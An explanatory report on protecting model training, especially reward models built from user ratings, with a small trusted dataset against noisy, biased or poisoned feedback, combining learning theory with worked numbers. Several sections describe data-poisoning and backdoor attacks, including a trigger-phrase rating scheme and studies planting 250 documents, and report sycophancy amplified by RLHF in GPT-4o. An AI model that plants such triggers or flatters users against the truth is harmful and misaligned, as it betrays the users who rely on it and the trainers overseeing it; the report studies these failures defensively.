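# How far a small trusted dataset can protect learning from large amounts of corrupted feedback

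## The problem: a few checked examples and a mass of unchecked ones

Machine-learning systems get their behaviour from data, but the people who train them can rarely check all of it because checking is slow and expensive. Unchecked data is plentiful, such as web pages, clicks, and ratings by paid annotators or other models. A fixed budget often buys either a small accurate dataset or a large doubtful one, as Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant observed in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), and many projects have some of each. How far the small dataset can protect a model trained mostly on the large one depends on how the trainers use the trusted data and on what is wrong with the rest.

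A *trusted set* is a small dataset of k examples that someone has checked and the trainers take to be correct. The *untrusted data* is a large dataset of n examples, an unknown part of which may be wrong, biased or planted. The *clean fraction*, α, is the share of the untrusted data that comes from the distribution of interest, which is the source the trainers wanted to learn from.

Suppose a company's chatbot users have left a million ratings, each a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. Its experts have marked 200 other answers good or bad and rewritten the bad ones. Here n is 1,000,000, k is 200, and α is unknown. If the company pooled the two datasets, the experts' verdicts would make up 0.02% of the total and would hardly change the result. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies almost the same situation, with good-or-bad feedback on single answers, but uses a much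 larger trusted set of 5% of the training data, equivalent to about 50,000 checked answers in this example.

### From ratings to a trained model

A language model is first trained to predict text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a large model at this stage was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It added George W. Bush's name and then continued with unrelated scraps of web text. Later training turns such a model into one that answers questions.

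*Supervised fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller collection of prompts paired with good responses, which the model learns to imitate. The experts' 200 corrected answers could be used here. But good responses take a lot of work to write, and many qualities, such as tone or harmlessness, have no single correct example. Liu, Shi and Sun's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. In *preference feedback*, raters therefore choose between responses or rate them one at a time.

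A *reward model*, usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number, learns from this feedback to score responses. For comparisons the standard recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. When raters instead give single answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the reward model predicts the chance of a thumbs-up.

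The next stage is *reinforcement learning*. The language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring responses more probable. Researchers call the language model at this stage a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each possible response. People don't see most of these responses. The reward model scores them in place of the raters, so an error it learned from the ratings affects every update.

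Some error is always there, for lack of data and because of human biases among other causes, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If training pushes hard enough against a faulty score, the score can keep rising while true quality falls, which is *overoptimization*. Trainers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, typically the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the policy π should maximize

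average reward − τ · D(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy, τ sets the strength of the penalty and D is the KL divergence.

### KL divergence, with two coins

The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how unlikely one distribution's samples are under another. For distributions P and Q it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

with the sum running over all outcomes x. The natural logarithm makes the unit the *nat*. Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Then

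D(P ‖ Q) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats

D(Q ‖ P) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

The two directions differ because each averages over tosses of a different coin. The fair coin often lands tails, which would be surprising from the biased coin, while the biased coin mostly lands heads, which is not very surprising from a fair one. Divergences add up over independent tosses, so ten tosses of the fair coin give on average 5.1 nats of evidence against the biased one (odds of about 165 to 1), and ten tosses of the biased coin give 3.7 nats against the fair one (about 40 to 1).

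A two-headed coin makes the asymmetry starker. Its divergence from a fair coin is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the fair coin's divergence from it is infinite, because a two-headed coin can never land tails. The training objective uses the trained policy's divergence from the reference policy, so the penalty is steep for giving responses that the reference policy would almost never give, and mild for dropping some of the responses that it does give.

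### Random errors, shared bias and planted examples

A low α can have very different causes, the mildest of which is independent random error. Suppose each user hits the wrong button 30% of the time, at random. Good answers then get 70% thumbs-up and bad ones 30%. The gap shrinks from 100 points to 40, but good answers still rank higher, and with 100 ratings per answer the average is typically within 5 points of its expected value. Most of the chatbot's answers have only one rating each, so the reward model has to average across similar answers, which still works reasonably well. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the labels on a random share of a public set of comparisons and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy at picking the better response by 0.9 percentage points. Its accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% swapped, and fell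 to chance only at 50%.

That depends heavily on the errors being independent. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls, the signal nearly disappeared, but most of it survived when the swaps fell on the clearest 30%. Real errors are probably more like the swaps on close calls. As Pan and colleagues argue, raters will mostly agree about a response that ignores an explicit instruction, but will split over two reasonable responses that make different trade-offs. Ordinary accuracy figures are also poor at revealing corruption. The tests that did reveal it in Wu's experiments need either several trained models or a reference known to be clean, and the need for a clean reference is one reason to have a trusted set.

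Shared bias is an error that many raters make in the same direction, and more data doesn't remove it. If 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it, a million ratings will measure that 60% to within a fraction of a percentage point, and the reward model will accurately learn the raters' preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this failure. Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what the user believes, even when it is wrong. The bias remains even though the analysis assumes unlimited data.

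Training then makes it larger. In the ideal solution of the penalized objective, the policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales, where r is the reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model has two equally likely responses to a prompt, one agreeing with the user and one correcting them. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing response, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. With τ = 1, the trained model agrees 60% of the time, matching the raters. With a weaker penalty, τ = 0.2, it agrees 88% of the time. Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement. They built prompts containing a user's mistaken belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

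OpenAI has already been in a position close to the chatbot company's. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that, among other changes, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Automated evaluations and trials with a small group of users looked good, but a few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and user trials, released the update, and began withdrawing it within days. The experts were right that something was wrong, but nobody had asked them to test for sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. This is a problem of *coverage*, which is how well trusted examples include the situations that turn out to matter.

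Replacing the users with an AI judge would not necessarily help. AI feedback is cheap to scale, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that it may carry the judge's own biases. A single judge applies those biases to every rating. Shared errors can also come from software bugs. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, ranked the wrong response first in nearly half of all examples and was found by manual inspection months after release.

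In *poisoning*, someone deliberately plants examples in the training data so that the trained model behaves as they want. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes attacks that degrade a model overall from attacks on a small set of targets. General degradation usually shows up in standard performance measures. A *backdoor* is much harder to find, because the unwanted behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular cue, the *trigger*. For example, someone could open a few hundred accounts with the chatbot company and give a thumbs-up to harmful answers whenever the prompt contains an odd phrase. If they rated everything else honestly, the company's averages would barely change.

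A small number of planted examples can also be enough to corrupt a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included poisoned documents, which were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model saw more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of planted examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. These experiments used whole documents and written answers, so 250 is not an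 estimate of how many thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings an attacker would need. But they do show that an α of 99.9%, which would be excellent against independent random errors, doesn't guarantee safety against planted examples.

### Why the untrusted data may fit two opposite answers

If exactly half of the million ratings are honest and the other half come from a script that presses the opposite button on the same mix of answers, good and bad answers both end up with 50% thumbs-up. The dataset would be identical if the script's ratings were the honest ones, so two opposite reward models fit it equally well. Any algorithm receives the same input in both cases and must return the same output, so it is wrong in at least one of them. Adding ten million more ratings of the same kind would not solve this problem.

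Charikar and colleagues make the argument in general form. When only half the data is real (α = ½), the fake half can have the same distribution as the real half except for a large shift. At α = 0.1, there can be nine fake populations, each as large and coherent as the real one, so the learner has ten candidates to choose from. If more than half the data is real, the fake data can't include a full-size copy of it, but can still cause smaller distortions.

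The same ambiguity exists for a single answer. Let p be the probability that the answer is truly good, μ the chance that a good answer gets a thumbs-down, and ν the chance that a bad one gets a thumbs-up. Pan and colleagues start from the relation

share of thumbs-up = (1 − μ − ν) · p + ν

If the observed share is 60%, p could be 0.6 with no errors, 1 with μ = 0.4, or 0 with ν = 0.6. With one observed number and three unknowns, noisy feedback alone is generally not enough to determine the error rates.

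A trusted set makes it possible to choose between the two mirror-image reward models, which is the idea behind what Charikar and colleagues call semi-verified learning. One correctly checked answer is enough, since the two models disagree about everything. Models that disagree less often are harder to separate. If two reward models disagree on 1% of answers, a random sample of 200 contains none of the disagreements 13% of the time. If they disagree on 0.1%, it contains none 82% of the time. If they disagree only when a prompt includes an attacker's secret phrase, the 200 answers will almost certainly not help tell them apart.

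### Where the 200 answers can enter

The company can use its checked answers in several ways, each with different requirements. What must be true of the trusted set and the corruption for each to work?

- The company can train several candidate models on the untrusted ratings and keep the one that agrees best with the experts.
- It can filter the ratings, much as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes for tens of millions of unverified comparisons, by discarding those that conflict with a reward model trained on human-verified examples.
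- It can add a *regularizer* to the training objective, a term that penalizes some solutions, in this case those that give low probability to the experts' corrected answers.
- It can fine-tune a model on the corrected answers and make that model the reference policy, so that later training pays a KL penalty for departing from it.
- It can mix the checked answers into the untrusted data during fine-tuning, a practice known as *interleaving*.
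- It can train on the untrusted data first and try to repair the model afterwards, with further training on the checked answers alone.

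## How many trusted examples theory says are needed

Theorists have studied a simplified version of the chatbot company's problem, which is whether 200 checked answers are enough. In the *semi-verified model* of Charikar and colleagues, the learner has n untrusted points and k verified ones. Some of the untrusted points are clean, and the rest can be anything, including points an adversary chose after seeing the clean ones. The aim is to find out how small k can be.

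Most of the results rely on a related model called *list-decodable learning*, which uses no trusted data. The learner may return a short list of answers instead of one, and it succeeds if at least one of them is close to the truth. For example, if the data contains nine fake populations that look as real as the genuine one, a list of ten answers can include one for each population.

### Choosing from the list

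About log(m) verified points are enough to find a good candidate in a list of m. Suppose each wrong candidate has at most an even chance of fitting any one verified point. Then a given wrong candidate has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting ten points. Each extra point halves that limit, so a list twice as long needs only one more point. For a list of 1,000 candidates, 17 verified points bring the chance that any wrong candidate fits them all below 1%.

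The even chance is a generous assumption, since two reward models may disagree only occasionally. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a more cautious figure for the company. With 95% confidence, 200 randomly chosen checked answers measure the accuracy of ten candidate models to within 12 percentage points each, provided that none of the models trained on those answers. For 1,000 candidates, the margin grows only to 16 points. Telling apart models of similar accuracy takes many more checked answers, because halving the margin requires four times as many.

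The reduction also works in the other direction. Suppose a method works with k verified points. A learner with none can draw k points at random from the untrusted data, treat them as verified, and run the method. All k are clean with probability α^k, so on the order of (1/α)^k draws will probably include a clean one, and the answers from all the draws form a list. With α = 0.1 and k = 3, 1,000 draws include an all-clean trio 63% of the time, and 3,000 draws do so 95% of the time. This is impractical for training models but useful for proving limits. If a problem requires a list of at least m answers, it also requires roughly log(m)/log(1/α) verified points.

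### How clustering limits planted data

The best-understood task is estimating the mean of the clean distribution. Each data point is a row of d numbers, and the clean distribution's standard deviation is at most σ in every direction. To move the estimate a long way, an attacker has to place points far from the clean ones or line up many of them in one direction. Either way, the planted points look different enough for an algorithm to put them in their own cluster. Planted points that blend in with the clean ones can shift the estimate only a limited amount.

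The variance of the clean points limits the damage. If a share s of these points has a mean at distance Δ from the overall clean mean, that share alone contributes at least sΔ² to the variance in that direction. The variance is at most σ², so Δ is at most σ/√s. The mean of any half of the clean points is therefore within about 1.4σ of the overall clean mean, and the mean of any 5% is within about 4.5σ.

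Charikar and colleagues use this to sketch a method that is far too slow to run but easy to follow. For example, 100 of 1,000 points are clean when α = 0.1.

1. Look for a group of 100 points that is as stable as clean data should be, meaning that any 5 or more of its points have a mean within 4.5σ of the group's mean.
2. Keep adding such groups to a collection, as long as each new group shares at most 5 points with every earlier one. There are only 1,000 points to go round, so the collection can never exceed 20 groups.
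3. Stop when no more groups qualify. The clean group must now share at least 5 points with some group in the collection, or it would have qualified itself.
4. The mean of those shared points is within 4.5σ of both groups' means, so the two means are at most 9σ apart.

So one of the at most 20 group means is within 9σ of the clean mean, whatever the attacker did with the other 900 points. In general, the error is of order σ/√α.

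Charikar and colleagues propose an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. It gives every data point its own estimate of the mean, penalizes spread among the estimates, and reduces the weight of any point that fits badly with averages of many other points' estimates. It outputs a list of order 1/α candidates. If n is at least d/α, one of them is very likely to be within a constant multiple of σ·√(log(2/α)/α) of the true mean.

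If that constant is one, the error at α = 0.1 is 5.5σ, which is small compared with the 32σ between a typical clean point and the mean in 1,000 dimensions. Getting within 5.5σ by averaging trusted points alone would take 33 of them, whereas choosing from a list of about ten candidates should take only a handful. If α is at least 0.51, the list has a single entry, so no trusted points are needed to choose from it.

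### Thirty-one trusted points in 1,000 dimensions

An error of several σ is too large for many purposes, and collecting more untrusted data doesn't reduce it. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, asked whether a longer list could contain a more accurate answer. They assumed that the clean data is Gaussian with a standard deviation of exactly 1 in every direction. To have one candidate within a distance ε of the true mean, they proved, it is enough to return

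L = exp( O( log²(1/α) / ε² ) )

candidates, and no method can manage with a list of a smaller order in the exponent. The number of dimensions does not appear in this formula. It follows that the learner needs on the order of log(L)/ε² trusted points, however many dimensions there are.

The number of trusted points needed doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, because choosing between two candidates is a one-dimensional problem. The learner projects the trusted points onto the line that joins the two candidates and checks which candidate is closer to their average. The noise along that line has a standard deviation of 1 however many dimensions there are. About 1/ε² points are enough for one comparison, and the factor log(L) makes it likely that the good candidate wins all of its comparisons. Without a list, the learner would have to estimate every coordinate of the mean from the trusted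 points alone.

Suppose that a quarter of the untrusted data is clean (α = 0.25), the target error is ε = 0.5 and there are 1,000 dimensions. With all the unspecified constants set to one,

log L = (ln 4)² / 0.5² = 1.92 / 0.25 = 7.7, so L is about 2,200

k = 7.7 / 0.5² = about 31 trusted points

With trusted data alone, the typical error from k points is √(d/k). For d = 1,000, a typical error of 0.5 requires 1,000/0.25 = 4,000 trusted points, and averaging 31 trusted points gives a typical error of 5.7.

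But the efficient version of the method requires an untrusted sample of order d^(log L) + e^L. At the values used here, the first term is about 10^23 and the second has 947 digits. The running time has a similar form, with further factors in the exponent. Chen and colleagues correctly call the method polynomial when α and ε are constants, since e^L doesn't change as d grows, but no one could run it at these values.

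Even the figure of 31 is optimistic. In the proof, the comparisons between candidates lose accuracy, and the final answer is only within 8ε of the truth. To guarantee an error of 0.5, the learner would have to use ε = 0.0625, which multiplies the number of trusted points by 8⁴, to about 126,000. That is far more than the 4,000 needed without any untrusted data, and the method would need fewer trusted points only above roughly 31,000 dimensions. A tighter proof could probably lower the 126,000. For now, the theorem is best read as showing that the amount of trusted data needed doesn't have to grow with dimension.

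It also depends heavily on the learner knowing the spread of the clean data. Charikar and colleagues analysed Gaussian data where the learner knows only that the standard deviation in each direction is *at most* σ. An adversary can then make the whole untrusted dataset look like a single round cloud centred on zero, with the clean points forming a slightly flattened cloud hidden off-centre inside it. The hidden cloud could be off-centre in any direction, and the number of well-separated possibilities grows exponentially with d. By the reduction described earlier, the number of trusted points must therefore grow in proportion to d. At α = 0.25, getting the error below about 0.22σ even half the time takes at least 499 trusted points in 1,000 dimensions and 49,999 in 100,000.

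### Crowds of unreliable raters

One person often rates several items, which gives ratings a structure that isolated data points lack. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, used this structure in a setting fairly close to the chatbot company's. There are n raters and n items, and a share α of the raters is reliable. The others can collude, and can know exactly how the reliable ones behave. A manager scores a few items personally and wants to find the best share β of all the items.

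The reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they should form one large cluster. There can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size, and the algorithm uses the manager's own scores to choose which to believe. Two raters will hardly ever have scored the same item, so the algorithm can't compare them directly. Instead, it fills in the missing scores by looking for a few rating patterns that could account for the whole table. If fewer than half of the raters are reliable, the algorithm needs the manager's scores, because the dishonest raters could copy the honest raters' scores but shuffle which items they apply to.

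Let ε be how far the average quality of the selected items may fall below that of the best possible selection, on a scale from 0 to 1. Up to constants, the manager has to score log(1/(αβε))/(βε²) items and each rater 1/(βα³ε⁴). Neither number grows with n. With α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, and constants again set to one, the manager has to score about 184 items, which the company's experts could do. But each rater has to score 80,000, which no user will do. Steinhardt and colleagues think the raters' workload is probably higher than necessary, while the manager's is already close to the minimum.

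The workload per rater can be tiny if there are enough raters. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, considered items that are simply good or bad, with each rater judging a random r of them. The good raters get each item wrong independently with probability p. A fixed number of verified items, which doesn't grow with n, is enough to recover nearly all the true values if

α > 1 / (2 − 2p)^r

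The table gives the smallest share of good raters that meets this condition.

| Items per rater (r) | Good raters never err | They err 10% of the time | They err 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 71% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 51% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 5.3% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

The threshold comes from comparing the verdicts of everyone who rated the same two items. There are four possible combinations of verdicts. If good raters never err and make up more than a quarter of this group, the correct combination gets more than a quarter of the votes regardless of what the others do. The four shares add up to 100%, so at least one combination must get a quarter or less, and the learner can rule it out. Doing this for every pair of items leaves only a limited number of substantially different ways to label the whole set, and the learner uses the verified items to choose one.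 At or below the threshold, the bad raters can make all the combinations equally common, and the dataset then contains no information. When each rater judges only one item and good raters never err, the bad raters do this by following the script from the previous section, which cancels out every honest rating.

The trade-off is again that the method needs a lot of untrusted data, on the order of n^r raters for n items. With 1,000 items, that is a million raters at r = 2 and 10^30 at r = 10. The number of verified items is fixed, but it can also be large. At r = 10, with up to 5% of the items wrong and a 5% chance of failure, the method needs about 660 verified items in principle (constants set to one), but around 60 million with the fast algorithm that Meister and Valiant propose.

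A small trusted set also cannot catch every error. Suppose the ratings establish only that the r items in a group are not all bad. Then up to r − 1 items anywhere in the collection could be bad, and finding them would take a number of verified items proportional to n.

The trusted labels in these results cover items chosen at random. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) describes a way to use them more efficiently. The algorithm asks a group of workers to label an item and accepts the majority's label if agreement is nearly unanimous, because such a large majority must include some reliable workers. If the group splits, the algorithm obtains a verified label and starts again with only the workers who agree with it, which raises the share of reliable workers. With this method, the chatbot company's experts could skip answers that nearly all users agree on, but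 it would fail on any answer that nearly all users get wrong.

### What the guarantees assume

All of these results require that some known minimum share of the untrusted data is clean. If α could be zero, the untrusted points might have nothing to do with the truth, and Charikar and colleagues note that they clearly can't reduce the need for trusted data. The algorithms take α as an input, but the company doesn't know its α. If it guesses too high, the algorithm may leave the clean cluster off the list because the cluster is smaller than the guess implies. Guessing low is safer but requires more trusted points and a longer list. In the Gaussian example, lowering α from 0.25 to 0.1 raises the number of trusted points from 31 to 85 and the number of candidates on the list from 2,200 to 1.6 billion.

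The definition of clean data is also strict. Steinhardt and colleagues call raters reliable if their errors are independent and they rank items in roughly the same order as the manager. Reliable raters can be harsher or more lenient than the manager, but a sincere user who prefers flattering answers does not qualify. If 60% of users always prefer flattery and 40% always prefer to be corrected, α is 0.4 and a few expert verdicts can identify the better group. If instead every user prefers flattery 60% of the time, α is zero and the theorems give no guarantee, even though the overall ratings could look identical in the two cases.

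The trusted points must come from the distribution of interest. Meister and Valiant give the example of a firm that has a large survey of customers' preferences and wants to know what students like. The survey doesn't record who is a student, but the firm can hire a few students to rate some random products and use their ratings to extract the preferences of all the students in the survey. If it hired retired people instead, it would extract retired people's preferences. So the experts' 200 verdicts determine whose standards the model will learn, though only on the kinds of answer that they cover. Random mistakes in the trusted set are less of a problem, because the manager's scores only have to be right on average. The timing of those scores does matter, so Steinhardt and colleagues have the manager score the items after the raters have finished, when dishonest raters can no longer tailor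 their ratings to the manager's.

The largest gap is between these settings and neural networks. The general theorem of Charikar and colleagues assumes a convex loss, which has no misleading local minima, and a neural network's loss is not convex. The guarantee is weak even for much simpler models. Logistic regression, which could serve as a basic model of thumbs-up ratings, meets the conditions of a result that needs only one verified point. However, its bound on the loss is of order 1/√α, or about 2 at α = 0.25, while always predicting 50% gives a loss of only 0.69.

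More recent work has improved the theory of classification without closing this gap. In *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) let an adversary replace a share η of the labelled examples. Their learner also has a trusted set of clean inputs without labels, which is cheaper to collect than a labelled one. For the company, this would be a random sample of real, unmarked prompts and answers. Fitting the corrupted data as closely as possible can give an error rate of 2η, because the classifier may be wrong both on the clean examples that remain and on those the adversary removed. Their method reduces the error to just over η, the best possible, by using a classifier that makes some of its choices at random. With 10% corruption, the error is then about 10% instead of 20%. The efficient algorithms are for simple classifiers, such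 as a single flat boundary between two classes, on well-behaved distributions such as Gaussians.

For neural networks, the theory still covers only the step of choosing among models. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any fixed set of models, so the company can use its 200 answers to compare ten networks, just as it can compare ten linear classifiers. No theorem guarantees that one of the ten networks is good, and the company still can't use the 200 answers to detect a backdoor whose trigger they don't contain.

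## How much weight the trusted examples should get

Apart from testing candidate models, the company could combine the experts' verdicts directly with the users' ratings, but it would then have to decide how much weight to give each. The semi-verified guarantees don't settle this, because they assume that some of the ratings are clean, and here every rating may share the same bias. The weights are easiest to work out when the company is estimating a single number.

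### The best mix of two averages

Suppose the company wants to know the average quality of its chatbot's answers, on a scale where individual scores have a standard deviation of σ. Experts score k random answers and are right on average. Users score n answers and overrate them by b on average. The experts' average has an expected squared error of σ²/k, which shrinks as they score more answers. The users' average has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n, and more ratings shrink only the σ²/n term.

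If the company gives the experts' average a weight of w and the users' average the rest, the expected squared error of the mix is

w² · σ²/k + (1 − w)² · (b² + σ²/n)

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = (b² + σ²/n) / (b² + σ²/n + σ²/k)

At this weight, the mix is as accurate as an average of k + σ²/(b² + σ²/n) expert scores. The users' ratings are therefore never worth more than σ²/b² expert scores, however many ratings there are.

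The table applies this to 100 expert scores and 1,000,000 user scores, with σ = 1. The last column covers the more realistic case where the company has to estimate b.

| Users' bias (b) | Best weight on the experts | Value of the mix in expert scores, b known | Value when the company estimates b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1,000,100 | about 210 |
| 0.01 | 1% | about 10,000 | about 210 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 200 | about 130 |
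| 0.2 | 80% | 125 | about 85 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 104 | about 90 |

If user ratings are biased by half a standard deviation, the average of a million of them is about as accurate as the average of four expert scores. Pooling all the scores would give the experts a weight of only 0.01%, so the pooled average would still be off by almost exactly half a standard deviation. That is much worse than ignoring the users and averaging only the expert scores.

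But the company doesn't know b. It can estimate b by comparing the two averages, but with 100 expert scores the experts' average has a standard error of 0.1, so the estimate is only accurate to within about 0.1. The company therefore can't distinguish a bias of 0.01, where the mix is as accurate as 10,000 expert scores, from a bias of 0.1, where it is as accurate as 200. Measuring b to within 0.01 would take about 10,000 expert scores, and with that many the company would hardly need the users' scores.

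The last column shows what happens if the company uses the measured gap in the formula as if it were the true bias. Even if the users are unbiased, their million ratings only about double the value of the experts' scores. At a bias of 0.2, the company would do better to ignore the ratings. A better formula could change these numbers but not remove the risk, because with normally distributed errors, any rule that beats the experts' average at some values of b must do worse at others. Using the ratings helps only if the bias is small, and the 100 expert scores can rule out only a large bias.

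### When to ignore the untrusted data

A classifier faces a similar trade-off. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied learners with a few labelled examples from the target distribution and many from a different source. An example is a spam filter that has learned from many people's email and must adapt to a new user who has marked only a few messages. The learner minimizes a weighted sum of its error rates on the two datasets, with weight w on the target examples. In this report's notation, their bound is

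error ≤ best achievable error + 4C · √(w²/k + (1 − w)²/n) + 2(1 − w) · A

with high probability. The middle term is the price of having limited data. C grows roughly with the square root of d, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set of possible classifiers is. For a linear classifier with 1,600 features, d is 1,601. The last term is the price of using the wrong data, and A has two main parts:

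- half the *divergence* between the two sources' inputs, which measures how much the rate of disagreement between any two classifiers can change from one source to the other
- λ, the lowest total error that any single classifier can achieve on the two sources together

With the two averages, a small weight on the users' average always helped if the company knew b, because the bias was squared in the error and a small amount of it added almost nothing. Here, however, the penalty is proportional to the weight on the untrusted data. Once k exceeds about d/A², the best choice under the bound is therefore to ignore the untrusted data completely, however much of it there is.

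Ben-David and colleagues tested these ideas on Amazon reviews, training linear classifiers to tell positive clothing reviews from negative ones, partly using reviews of other products. With d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 clothing reviews. The bound was too loose to predict error rates, but test error roughly followed its shape, first falling and then rising as the weight on clothing reviews increased. The weight that minimized the bound also gave low test error.

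The learner can estimate the divergence from unlabelled examples by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. Estimating λ requires target labels, and as Ben-David and colleagues point out, anyone with enough of those wouldn't need the other source. They assumed λ was negligible for product reviews, which is reasonable, since "excellent" is praise for a book or a coat. For the chatbot company, λ matters most. If the experts mark a random sample of the answers that users rate, the inputs have the same distribution and the divergence is zero. But if experts and users disagree about 10% of the answers, any classifier must be wrong by one standard or the other on that 10%, so λ is at least 0.1.

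Taken literally, the formula then puts the threshold at about 160,000 expert verdicts for a 1,600-feature classifier, and far higher for a large neural network. Real thresholds can be much lower, because the bound has to cover the worst case. *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) reports one for classifying news articles in African languages, using simple models with no pretraining. When labelled news in other African languages was added, the first 25 to 100 labels in the target language were worth several times as many labels used alone. Beyond a few hundred target labels, the added data lowered accuracy. The experiment pooled the languages without weighting them, so giving the other languages less weight might have let them help at higher label counts.

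### Measuring the error and subtracting it

Estimating the users' bias and subtracting it is useful when users and experts score some of the same answers, because the company can then see the users' error on each one. If the company has only a separate average from each group, the estimated bias is the users' average minus the experts' average. Subtracting that from the users' average gives the experts' average, which the company already had.

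Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine-learning predictions. The estimate of an average is

average cheap score on the large set − average of (cheap score − trusted score) on the trusted set

The variance of the corrected estimate is the variance of the gap between cheap and trusted scores, divided by the number of trusted examples k, plus a term that becomes negligible when the large set is big enough. A constant bias of any size cancels out. Suppose an automatic judge overrates answers by 0.5 on average, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.3. With 100 expert scores, the corrected estimate is as good as one from about 1,100 expert scores. With the same bias, the weighted mix was only as good as an estimate from 104.

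The two sets must be random samples from the same population, and the judge must not have learned from the trusted examples used for the correction. Angelopoulos and colleagues also extend the method to other quantities, such as logistic regression coefficients, by correcting the average gradient of the loss instead of an average score.

If the judge's errors vary a lot, the plain correction can be less accurate than the trusted scores alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adapting the correction to the quality of the judge's scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the method multiplies all the judge's scores by an adjustable number c, and that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed c even if the judge is biased. Setting c to 0 uses only the trusted scores, and setting it to 1 gives the plain correction.

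How much this can save depends on the correlation ρ between the cheap and trusted scores. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that even with unlimited cheap scores, the best choice of c multiplies the effective number of trusted scores by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.33, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 5.3. When every score is either right or wrong, there is a proof that no other unbiased method can do better without modelling how the scores depend on individual prompts.

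This is discouraging for the company's thumbs-up data. Suppose half the answers are good and users press the wrong button 30% of the time at random. The correlation between a user's rating and the truth is then 0.4, and the factor is 1.19. For measuring the share of good answers, adding a million such ratings to 200 expert verdicts would give about the same precision as 238 expert verdicts alone. The ratings would help far more if the company already knew the error rate, but it has to estimate that from the same 200 verdicts.

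### Why a judge no better than the model saves at most half

AI developers increasingly use one language model to grade another, and the newest model is often better than the judge. Dorner and colleagues proved that using the judge's verdicts can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by at most a factor of two if those verdicts agree with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right.

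High agreement is easy to achieve when most answers are correct, so it is a poor guide to how many expert labels a judge can replace. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge rejects all ten wrong answers but also ten correct ones. Its verdicts are right 90% of the time, but only half of its rejections are deserved. The squared correlation is 0.44, so the factor is 1.8. A judge that approved every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but its verdicts would contain no information about which answers were correct.

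Using the judge without correction is riskier still. Dorner and colleagues consider a group of models that each get right everything the judge gets right, and more. In a two-way classification task, every additional correct answer contradicts the judge and counts as a mistake, so the judge ranks the best model last. In a less extreme case, Llama-3 70B, a judge with 79% accuracy, ranked the ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, badly out of order.

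The measured savings were mostly below the limit. On MMLU, the savings factor exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It came close to two in some cases when GPT-4 replaced human experts on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot responses. Using probabilities instead of the judge's yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor slightly, but it stayed below two for models about as good as the judge.

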